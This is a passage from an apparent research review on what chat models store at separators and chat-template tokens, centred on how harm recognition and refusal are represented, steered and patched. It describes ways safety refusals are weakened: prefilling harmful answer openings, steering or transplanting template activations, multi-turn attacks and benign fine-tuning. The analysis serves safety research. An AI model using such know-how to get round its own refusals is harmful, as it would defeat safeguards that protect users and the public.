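The comparison between image and text models is weaker for the outliers themselves. Massive activations in text models are so large that later layers can read little except a constant from a sink. An outlier vector in an image model is only about ten times as long as its neighbours, so its other coordinates may still be readable. If so, the best candidates for registers in text are delimiters with ordinary vector lengths.

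### SepLLM: keeping the separators and dropping the text

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) noticed that Llama 3 8B Instruct pays more attention to commas, full stops and newlines than to nouns and verbs. They suspected that each separator summarises the segment before it. If so, the model should be able to work without that segment's words once they are far enough back in the text.

SepLLM applies this with a modified attention mask. Each token can attend to the first few tokens of the prompt, all earlier separators, and the nearest $n$ tokens. Suppose a prompt begins "The train left Oslo at nine, and it reached Bergen at four." With $n = 256$, a token 500 positions later can attend to the comma and the full stop, but not to "Oslo" or "nine". The software can then delete the masked tokens' keys and values from the cache.

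Chen and colleagues trained a model with this mask from the start, so it had to learn to put information into separators. They also applied the mask to Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training, and only this second setting can show what existing chat models already do.

The table gives training-free results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). All the restricted versions also keep the first three tokens.

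| Tokens available to later positions | Share of cache used on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 100% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Separators and nearest 256 | 47.4% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Nearest 256 only | 26.0% | 68.6% | 62.1% |
| Nearest 380 only | 47.5% | 71.4% | 63.4% |
| Every fourth token and nearest 256 | 49.1% | 72.3% | 62.9% |

The most useful control, in the last row, keeps about as many distant tokens as SepLLM but chooses them by position, and it scores five points lower on GSM8K. The kind of separator matters too. Cutting the list of separators from nine to four barely changed accuracy, but cutting it to two lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 70.4% while reducing the cache by only another 1.5 percentage points.

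This is decent evidence that an ordinary chat model can get something useful from separators in place of the text before them, but it is less clear what. The GSM8K prompts contain eight worked examples followed by the question. A question and its solution will usually fit within the nearest 256 tokens, so the distant text is mostly worked examples. The separators may therefore preserve the style and layout of a good solution but very few facts. The model also kept most of its accuracy without any distant separators.

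Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a single fact planted in a long text, which would be better evidence of stored content. The model usually found it, but in the Llama 3 version of the test, the first two and last two layers kept full attention, so they could attend to the fact directly.

Separators can carry more of the context when the model is trained with the mask. A model with 160 million parameters, trained with the mask and $n = 64$, correctly predicted the last word of a passage 29.0% of the time. Accuracy was 26.7% without distant separators and 33.3% with full attention. With $n = 128$, SepLLM reached 33.2%.

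Existing models also adapt to the mask quickly. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K with the mask, slightly above its original score. The base model, which has no chat training, needed 500 steps to match its original score. Chen and colleagues infer that the instruction-tuned model's internal vectors already suit the method better. This is a single comparison, so it is weak evidence that chat training is responsible.

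### Labels in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the real question. In news classification, each example might consist of "Article:", the article's text, "Answer:", and a category such as "Business". *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) investigates which of these tokens the model reads when it answers the final question.

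They divided the examples into template tokens ("Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (punctuation and words like "the" and "of"), and content tokens (the other words of the article). They first ran the whole prompt as usual, so every token could attend to the tokens before it. Then they let the final question attend to only some of these types. It could always attend to the category names and the opening instruction.

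The table shows average accuracy over six classification datasets, with four examples per prompt.

| Visible to the final question | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Content only | 34.3% | 41.2% | 38.0% | 47.9% |
| Stopwords only | 53.2% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 72.3% |
| Template only | 56.9% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
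| Template and stopwords | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
| Template and stopwords, with content deleted from the prompt | 44.3% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 70.4% |

Hiding the content words hardly affects accuracy, even though they greatly outnumber the other tokens. Every model comes within four points of its full accuracy with the template tokens alone. Bai and colleagues report the same pattern in the chat versions of Llama 2, except on one dataset of questions.

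The last two rows bear most directly on whether template tokens carry content. In both, the final question can attend to the same types of token, but only in the first of the two were the content words present when the model computed the remaining tokens' vectors. Their presence adds between 5.5 and 17.9 points, so some information from the content must have passed into the tokens that stayed visible.

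Deleting the content reduces the articles to stray commas and "the"s, and a prompt this odd could lower accuracy by itself. Filling the examples with unrelated articles would have been a fairer comparison. The category names, which come after the articles, also stayed visible throughout, so they may have carried part of the information.

The reported effect of hiding only the template tokens is harder to trust. In the main results, hiding them lowers Llama 7B's average accuracy on three of the datasets to about 30%. In a rerun with up to ten times as many test questions, accuracy is about 69%, compared with roughly 82% when nothing is hidden. The lower figures are nearly identical to those for "content only", so they may be a copying error. The rerun suggests that the template tokens matter but the model can partly do without them.

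Bai and colleagues also replaced the labels with random strings. Llama 13B's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.3% when the same strings appeared in every example, and to 24.3% when they changed between examples. Accuracy is therefore higher when a label has a familiar meaning and repeats exactly. Role markers in a chat template have both properties, but "Answer:" is ordinary text that helps the model predict what kind of word comes next, and an end-of-turn token provides much less of that information.

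### Inserted newlines and image delimiters

A separator can also help a model without summarising anything. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models long lists of numbers and asked them to count, compare or locate values. Replacing the usual delimiter with a newline after every 16 numbers raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 69.9%. When the task was to find the last 1 in a string of zeros and ones, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 86.6%. Among Qwen3 models, the gains began at 4 billion parameters, and the smallest model did worse with the newlines.

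*SepSeq* explains the gains by attention. Newlines attract more attention than commas, which leaves less for numbers in earlier segments, so the model concentrates on the current one. The measurements do show less attention between segments. But the mathematical argument for it is incomplete. If a newline increases the sum in the softmax denominator from $Z$ to $Z'$, the weight on another token changes from

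$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z'}.$$

The factor $Z/Z'$ is the same for every $j$, so numbers in the current segment lose the same proportion of their weight as distant ones. For the model to focus on the current segment, the scores $s_{ij}$ must change too.

The newlines might also store something, such as a running count. *SepSeq* does not test this, though averaging the newlines' vectors would be one way to do so. On the simpler tasks, however, newlines, carriage returns and backslashes gave similar accuracies, between 79.8% and 82.8%. That fits better with the model benefiting from regular boundaries than with it having learned to use newlines in particular to summarise. The boundaries may help the model work through the list row by row.

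Image delimiters give a clearer example of a marker that acts within its own segment. Models that accept several images place special tokens before and after each one. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that each image's tokens attend strongly to that image's own delimiter and very little to those of other images. The delimiter therefore adds nearly the same vector to every token in its image. Lee and colleagues call this shared addition a tag, as does the "catch, tag, release" account of sinks. For tokens in the third image, the third delimiter contributed about 15 times as much as the second and 30 times as much as the first.

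The delimiter that an image's tokens attend to comes before the image, so the tag can't be a summary of the image. The role marker at the start of a message also comes before the message's words, so it could tag them without containing any information about them.

The choice of delimiter matters. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, removing the delimiters lowered accuracy on a multi-image test from 59.9% to 53.5%. Replacing them with a different special token that marked the same boundaries gave 53.9%, hardly better than removing them, because the model had learned to use the original delimiters in training.

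Lee and colleagues then strengthened the tags by multiplying the delimiters' vectors by a constant greater than one. This roughly halved the attention from the third image to the first two and raised accuracy to 63.1%. Larger models mostly gained less. They also tried the method on text, using the separators between documents or tables, but accuracy on questions about tables rose only from 37.4% to 37.8% in the smaller of two models. Because they chose the settings on the test data, gains this small are weak evidence that the method helps with text.

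### End-of-turn tokens as summaries of past turns

If a comma can stand in for a clause, an end-of-turn token might stand in for a whole message. It comes after the message, is identical in every turn, and stays in the cache for the rest of the conversation.

None of these studies tests the idea directly. *SepLLM* mentions long dialogues as a reason for its method, but its separators are punctuation marks and white space, and its tests on very long inputs use books. Bai and colleagues studied labels that they wrote into the prompt as ordinary text. *SepSeq* studied number lists, and Lee and colleagues studied images.

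Such a summary would save the model computation but add no new information. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the key-value cache contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. With full attention, the model can look up a detail from the first message directly, and ordinary training never forces it to rely on an old end-of-turn token instead. This weakens the case for expecting a summary at that token.

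An end-of-turn token would also have to compress far more text than a separator does. SepLLM keeps between one in four and one in five of the distant tokens, and each separator follows a few words or a sentence. Keeping only the end-of-turn token of a 300-token message would mean keeping one token in 300. That token might still hold the topic, the language or whether the user asked for something harmful, but probably not a list of names and dates.

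Bai and colleagues' method could settle much of this. A researcher would run a conversation normally, then hide the text of the first exchange from the latest message and reply while leaving the exchange's end-of-turn tokens visible. Hiding those tokens as well would show how much they contribute. The messages in between could also pass the information on, so the researcher would have to hide the first exchange's text from them too, or test a conversation with only two exchanges.

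Even then, performance might drop only because the model needs a boundary marker. To rule this out, the researcher could replace the end-of-turn vectors with those from a different conversation of the same length. This would keep the boundaries, but any summary in the vectors would be of the wrong exchange. Repeating the test with the last full stop of each message would show whether the end-of-turn token holds anything that ordinary punctuation does not.

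## Where harm recognition and refusal appear in the prompt

Most of what researchers know about the contents of closing template tokens concerns harm and refusal. In several families of chat models, the vector at the last instruction token mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the vector at the last closing template token mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The last template token also seems to get its safety-relevant information mainly from the template tokens just before it, and much less from the request directly. This is better evidence that the model uses the information in these tokens than anyone has for separators. But it doesn't show whether those template tokens hold a decision to refuse or only a summary of the request, which other tokens in the same position might also hold.

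### One formula at two positions

The usual way to look for either signal is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual-stream vector at one token position and one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

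The result is a unit vector. Projecting a new prompt's vector onto it gives a score for how closely the prompt resembles the harmful set.

Arditi and colleagues applied this method to refusal in 2024. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi's team took the vectors from the closing template tokens, and adding the resulting direction to the model's state on harmless prompts made the model refuse them. This effect gave the "refusal direction" its name. However, *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a later finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole cones of directions can each control refusal. That fits with the eleven distinct categories that Joad and colleagues found.

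There is a problem with the name, because the researcher sorts the prompts by harm and not by refusal. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two labels nearly coincide. As a simplification, suppose that the vector at some position is

$$h = c + y\,u + r\,w,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and $u$ and $w$ are the parts of the vector that depend on each. The difference between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones is then $u + w$. Those two groups alone can't show how much of the direction is about harm and how much is about refusal.

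Chua and colleagues use the same formula and the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute two directions. They call the one at the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one at the last template token the refusal direction. Because the calculations differ only in token position, other evidence is needed to justify these names.

### Prompts that separate harm from refusal

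Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by including prompts that the model wrongly answers or wrongly refuses. They sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. The first two groups each define a cluster of vectors. For prompts in the other two groups, they measured which cluster's centre was closer at each layer.

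| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last closing template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | harmful and refused | harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | harmless and answered | harmful and refused |

Hidden states at the last instruction token cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, regardless of how the model responds, while those at the last template token cluster by whether it refuses.

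The clustering shows only which component is larger at each position. In the simplified equation, a harmful prompt that the model answers has the vector $c + u$. Its distance from the refused harmful centre, $c + u + w$, is the length of $w$, and its distance from the answered harmless centre, $c$, is the length of $u$. It therefore joins the harmful cluster whenever $u$ is longer than $w$, and the same comparison determines where a refused harmless prompt goes. A smaller refusal component could still be present at the last instruction token, and some harmfulness could remain at the last template token.

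Zhao and colleagues also looked at the neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 meant every closing template token and the three tokens before them. When results were averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where both groups of misbehaving prompts sorted by harm in every model. Earlier tokens do worse, as expected, because they don't have access to the whole request. The template tokens have access to the same words as the last instruction token, plus a few markers that are identical for every prompt, so new information about the request can't explain why their vectors sort the prompts differently.

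The finding at the last instruction token has a weakness that findings at the template positions don't share. The closing template tokens are the same in every prompt, but the last instruction token may be a question mark, a full stop or the word "explosives", and its vector partly reflects which token it is. If the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end in a noun and the harmless ones in a full stop, a difference of means will reflect these endings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained how prompts scored along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

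This could affect the clustering too. If the answered harmful prompts come from the same collections as the refused ones, the two groups will often end in the same way and might cluster together for that reason. The endings are probably not the full explanation, though. When the same researchers subtracted the average score for each last token, pairs of models trained on the same data recipe still largely agreed on which prompts scored high. The corrected correlation averaged 0.74 across 21 of the recipes, about the same as for the refusal direction.

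### Comparing models that disagree

A larger replication avoids relying on harm labels. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied 15 models from four developers and made use of the fact that models refuse different things. For each pair of models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered, between 115 and 317 prompts per pair. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which a score from A's vectors picks out the prompts that A refused, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the equivalent for B. Their disagreement statistic is

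$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If both models' scores measure the same property of the text and rank the prompts identically, $\Pi$ is zero. B answered every prompt that A refused, so a score with an AUC of 0.7 for A's refusals has an AUC of 0.3 for B's. If each model's score predicts its own refusals with an AUC of 0.7, $\Pi$ is 0.4. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated $\Pi$ for each model's probability of opening its reply with a typical refusal word, which is about as direct a measure of the coming decision as a single token can give. $\Pi$ was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another.

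The scores from the last instruction token were largely shared between models and mostly independent of what each model decided, while those from the last template token followed each model's own decision. So the two-position finding also holds in newer models, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3, and under a test that is hard to pass by accident.

Harmfulness scores read at the instruction token are only weakly linked to refusal. Mishra and colleagues ran a regression on reworded prompts, controlling for whether a prompt was harmful and how many other models refused it. A rise of one standard deviation in the instruction-token score from Latent Guard, a detector built on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.4. The same rise in the score from Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that has no access to the model's vectors, multiplied them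 by about 1.9.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models shared a plan to refuse, it would cancel out of the disagreement statistic. A score that is independent of refusal may also still be a poor measure of harm. The signal at the instruction token got much worse when they reworded the prompts, as one would expect if it partly tracks surface features such as the last word.

If models represent harm and refusal separately, training should be able to damage one without the other. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar split when the fine-tuning data are harmless. These results are consistent with separate signals but are weak evidence on their own, because any model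 that can follow a conversation about explosives has to represent the subject, and a probe may be able to recover harm from that representation.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the last template token. The vectors there may represent harm after all. If the model misclassified some harmful prompts as harmless, it would answer them, and their vectors would fall in the harmless cluster.

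Ordinary steering doesn't show whether the harm and refusal directions represent different concepts, because adding either one to the model's state makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. The directions are quite different, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 would mean identical, and 0 perpendicular), but they could still represent the same concept.

Zhao and colleagues built a task in which recognising harm and refusing require opposite answers. The prompt states what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They call this reply inversion, because the correct answer for a harmful request is now affirmative.

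| The user wants to | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a plain request produces a refusal, and adding it here produces "Certainly". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful explains both results. One that merely favoured either negative-sounding words or agreement could explain only one of them.

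The cake row is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model outputs "No" without steering and a direction with no effect would give the same result. The bomb row is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a request that the model already classifies as harmful should make "Certainly" even more likely, but the answer changes to "No". This counts against the idea that the last template token holds a mistaken judgement of harm.

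One reader of the paper's online summary objected to the word "refusal" here. The refusal rate in this test is how often the model answers "No", but refusing would mean declining to answer the question. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produces the answer "No", then it has failed to make the model refuse, and the direction may not control refusal.

The authors agreed that the figure counts "No" answers, since the prompt allows only two replies. They defended the name on functional grounds, because steering along the direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal in that context, which may be shallower than a true refusal. They expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No" if it were not instructed to choose between two words. They also left open whether models have any concept of declining beyond producing the tokens that express it.

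That is a reasonable reply, but it is also a large concession. A direction that favours "Sorry", "I cannot" or "No", depending on the context, is roughly what one would expect at the position that predicts the first word of the model's response. There is fairly strong evidence that harm is a separate signal at the last instruction token, but much weaker evidence that the last template token holds a decision to refuse rather than the opening word of a refusal.

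### The directions at different depths

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and then diverge, differing most between layers 20 and 28. By layer 27 the directions are nearly perpendicular. Chua and colleagues report the same separation in all five model families they tested.

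One interpretation is that the middle layers at the last template token copy the model's assessment of harm from the end of the request, and later layers turn it into a refusal. In that case, only the late layers would contain anything new.

But the directions might diverge in the late layers only because the two positions predict different tokens. The model uses the vector at the last instruction token to predict the end-of-turn token, whatever the request was, and the vector at the last template token to predict the first word of the reply. This difference would make the directions diverge even if the model had no separate concept of refusal.

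Chua and colleagues have some evidence against this. They computed two more directions from vectors averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, where no single next word should dominate. At layer 27, the refusal direction from the template still lined up with the one from the reply, and the two harmfulness directions also lined up. So the template's refusal direction seems to reflect more than a single next word. However, they got the reply's refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies that they had produced by intervening on the template's refusal direction, which could have created some of the agreement.

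### Attention from the last token

If the model stores information in the closing template tokens, some later position has to read it. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* examines the most obvious candidate, the last template token. Leong and colleagues tested six models: Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They made a separate set of length-matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests for each model, because the models split text into tokens differently.

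For every attention head, they added up the attention that the last position $T$ pays to a region $R$, either the request or the closing template tokens, and averaged it over $N$ prompts:

$$\alpha_R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{i \in R} A^{(j)}_{T,i}.$$

The attention shift is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts,

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}.$$

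A head that gives the template tokens 20% of its attention on harmless prompts and 50% on harmful ones has a shift of 0.3 for the template. In all six models, some heads moved a lot of attention from the request to the template when the request was harmful. The distribution of shifts across heads had a long positive tail for the template and a long negative tail for the request.

These two findings are not independent, because a head's attention weights sum to one. Any increase in attention to the template must come from the request, unless attention to the opening markers falls instead.

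Leong and colleagues illustrate the shift with head 21 in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B. In this head, the last position attends to the word "tea" on a harmless prompt and to "assistant" in the assistant header on a harmful one. The head may be looking up a verdict stored at "assistant", but the shift could also be a result of the refusal and not a cause. The head might normally pick out the topic so that the reply can begin with it. When the model is about to refuse, there is no topic to pick out, but the head's attention must still fall on some token, so "assistant" could be serving as a small attention sink.

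### Patching the request and the template separately

The two explanations predict different effects from changing the information stored at the template tokens. If those tokens are sinks with nearly constant values, replacing their values with those from another prompt should have almost no effect.

Leong and colleagues tried this by running the model on a harmful prompt and replacing the value vectors of either the request tokens or the closing template tokens with those from the matched harmless prompt. They left the last position unchanged in both conditions, since changing it would directly change the measurement.

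They measured the outcome with a compliance score instead of complete replies. It is another difference of means, this time harmless minus harmful, taken from the last position in the last layer:

$$m(x) = x_T^{L} \cdot (\mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}).$$

In cross-validation, this probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 98.7%, give or take 0.7 points. To compare models, they scaled the change in the score by the gap between the two unpatched prompts, which gives the normalised indirect effect:

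$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{m(\text{harmful, patched}) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and a value of 1 means it raised the harmful prompt's score to that of its harmless partner. If a harmful prompt scores −10, its harmless partner scores 10 and patching raises the score to 5, the effect is 15/20, or 0.75. The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, since it would give successful patches negative values.

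Leong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching both regions together, then patched them cumulatively, starting with the most important. Patching the template's values in just a handful of heads had a large effect. The effect of patching the request's values stayed small, and in most models it remained far smaller than the template's even as they patched more heads.

This rules out the simplest version of the sink explanation, because the values at the template tokens vary with the request and affect the score. It also shows that the last position relies on the template tokens. When Leong and colleagues patched the template, the score moved towards compliance even though the last position could still attend to the original harmful request. Changing the template tokens' state can also suppress refusal in complete replies, so the effect isn't limited to the probe.

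### A decision or a copy of the request?

Leong and colleagues conclude that the models' safety mechanisms are anchored in the template. The patching result supports a narrower claim, because the template tokens have already attended to the request by the time the last position attends to them.

When Leong and colleagues replaced the request's values, they left the template tokens as the model had computed them from the harmful request. The end-of-turn token and assistant header could therefore still have held a full representation of that request, including its harmfulness. Because the template is the same in both prompts, all the difference between them originates in the request, so the small effect of patching it doesn't mean that the request has little influence. The experiment compares the direct route from the request to the last position with the route through the template, and finds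 that most of the safety-relevant information passes through the template.

This is enough for the test of use, because a register can hold a copy as long as the model reads it. But the experiment doesn't show what the copy contains, because the paired prompts match only in length. The result would look the same if the template tokens held a neutral summary, such as "wants instructions for reading a book", and the last position then computed whether to refuse.

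The compliance score has the same problem, because Leong and colleagues fitted it to harmful and harmless prompts. It therefore separates harmful requests from harmless ones at least as directly as it separates refusal from compliance. Because the score comes from the last position in the last layer, much of it could also reflect the first word of the reply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the answers, so an accuracy of 98.7% at that position isn't surprising.

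Leong and colleagues also fitted probes at each of Llama 3 8B's closing template tokens. When the model recognised and refused a disguised harmful request, the share of vectors that the probes classed as harmful at the last few positions, including "assistant", was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle layers. The choice of the reply's first word doesn't explain the signal at "assistant", which could reflect harm, refusal or both.

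A better experiment would transplant less. One option is to use pairs on the same subject, such as a request to make an explosive and a question about the history of explosives, so that the topic stays nearly constant. Another is to leave most of the template token's vector alone and carry over only its component along one direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \big(v \cdot (h' - h)\big)\,v,$$

where $h$ comes from a harmless prompt and $h'$ from a refused harmful one. If carrying over the refusal component at the end-of-turn token made the model refuse the harmless request, and carrying over the harmfulness component from the same token did not, then that token would hold something closer to a decision. If only the whole vector worked, a general summary would be the better guess.

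Neither version would show that the template tokens are special. Leong and colleagues group the last instruction token with the rest of the request and treat all the template tokens before the last as one block, so it isn't clear whether the last position draws more on template tokens in particular or on whatever comes late. Patching a few neutral words at the end of the user's message would help settle this.

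### Measurements at the end of each turn

All of this concerns single requests. In a longer conversation, the harmful purpose may be spread over several messages that each look innocent, and every user message has its own last token and end-of-turn token. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez measured both positions throughout such conversations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

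They computed several harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message: one from harmful and harmless goals presented alone, one from the same goals presented after harmless filler turns, and one from the final turns of full conversations. At the end-of-turn token, they computed a direction from the difference between conversations that ended in a harmful answer and those that didn't, and used it as a proxy for refusal.

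Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, mostly in the middle and late layers. According to the methods, the harmfulness directions come from the last token of the user's message, although the abstract places this result at the end-of-turn token that follows. The finding is therefore about the end of the user's text rather than the template. The direction from the end-of-turn token separated outcomes less well and less consistently, and was largely different from the harmfulness directions.

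Husieva and Alvarez suggest that harm is easier to detect in later messages because those messages are more explicit. They built their best direction from final turns, so it should work best on turns near the end, which probably contributes too.

The weak result at the end-of-turn token may not be a failure to replicate Zhao and colleagues, because the two studies differ in two respects. First, the labels behind the weak result are a noisy measure of refusal, since a conversation can fail to produce a harmful answer without the model refusing. Second, the end-of-turn token is the first of the closing template tokens, while Zhao and colleagues measured at the last. The signal should be weaker at the end-of-turn token if refusal develops gradually across the template, or if the signal at the last token mostly reflects the first word of the reply.

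Husieva and Alvarez made a comparison that bears on whether turn markers matter. They presented the latest message with its full history, without any history, and with the whole conversation merged into a single user message. Removing the history generally made harm more difficult to detect, so information from earlier turns reaches the current one. Merging the turns generally had the same effect, even though all the words were still there.

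The boundaries between turns therefore seem to help, perhaps because the model collects information at them. But merging the turns also puts the model's earlier replies inside the user's message, a format that chat training rarely includes, and that alone could disturb the measurement. The study has no interventions, so it can't show whether the model processes the latest message by drawing on earlier end-of-turn tokens or on the words of the earlier turns.

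## How recognition becomes refusal at the answer boundary

A chat model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so some further step must turn recognition into refusal. Much of that step seems to happen at the answer boundary, the position that predicts the first visible word of the answer. Attention brings in information about the request, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for words like "Sorry" over words like "Sure". This is some evidence against the idea that template tokens store a finished decision to refuse, but the main measurement detects only upcoming words and would miss a decision stored in another form.

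### Why the first words matter

Interest in this position grew out of a finding about outputs. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. They gave both models the same harmful instructions and harmful answers, and at each token $k$ of the answer they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

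$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

The first few tokens of an answer strongly influence the rest. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, the chat models almost never gave harmful answers on their own, but did so more than half the time when given the opening of one.

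Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. When they trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the models were often harder to jailbreak.

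If safety training mostly changes the opening words of a response, the natural place to look for internal changes is the position where the model predicts the first word.

### Scoring each layer's contribution to refusal

Weng and colleagues do this with two scores. The Refusal Evidence Score (RES) measures how strongly a residual-stream vector $h$ favours refusal words over compliance words as the next token:

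$$z(h) = W_U\,\phi(h), \qquad \mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ holds an output vector for each token. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The logit lens is a common technique that applies the output step to vectors from earlier layers, as if the model stopped there.

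The Refusal Writing Score (RWS) is the change in RES when a layer adds its attention or MLP output. For the MLP in layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell),$$

and for attention it is $\mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell)$.

Suppose each set had only two tokens, and one MLP changed their scores on a harmful prompt as follows.

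| | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| After the MLP | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.81 |

The refusal words go from less than half as likely as the compliance words to about six times as likely, and the MLP's writing score is about 2.6. If the same MLP raises the RES by 0.4 on a harmless prompt, the difference between the two scores is 2.2. Weng and colleagues average this difference over many prompts and call it $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$. Subtracting the harmless score removes any push towards refusal that a layer gives to every prompt.

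The scores have a property that affects how to interpret them. Each one is the difference between two consecutive states, so they add up to the change from the first state to the last. At a template token, the first state is the same for every prompt. Therefore

$$\sum_\ell \left(\Delta\mathrm{RWS}^A_\ell + \Delta\mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell\right) = \overline{\mathrm{RES}}_{\text{harmful}}(x_L) - \overline{\mathrm{RES}}_{\text{harmless}}(x_L),$$

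where $x_L$ is the final vector. The total is just how much more the model's output favours refusal words on harmful prompts. A large total at the answer boundary means that the model is about to refuse, which anyone could learn from its next-word probabilities. The scores add something new only in how they divide the total between attention and MLPs, and between early and late layers.

### What post-training changes

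Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar sentence structure.

Linear probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make it easier to detect. In all 36 models, probes did better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs, with the largest gap in the early layers. The architecture partly explains this gap, because information about the request can reach a template token only through attention.

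Refusal writing changed much more. Post-training increased the MLPs' net writing in all 18 pairs and attention's in 12, and the MLPs wrote more than attention in every instruction-tuned model.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative writing relative to positive, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing relative to positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing towards refusal words relative to random words, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
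| Writing towards refusal words relative to random words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Final quarter's share of positive MLP writing (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |

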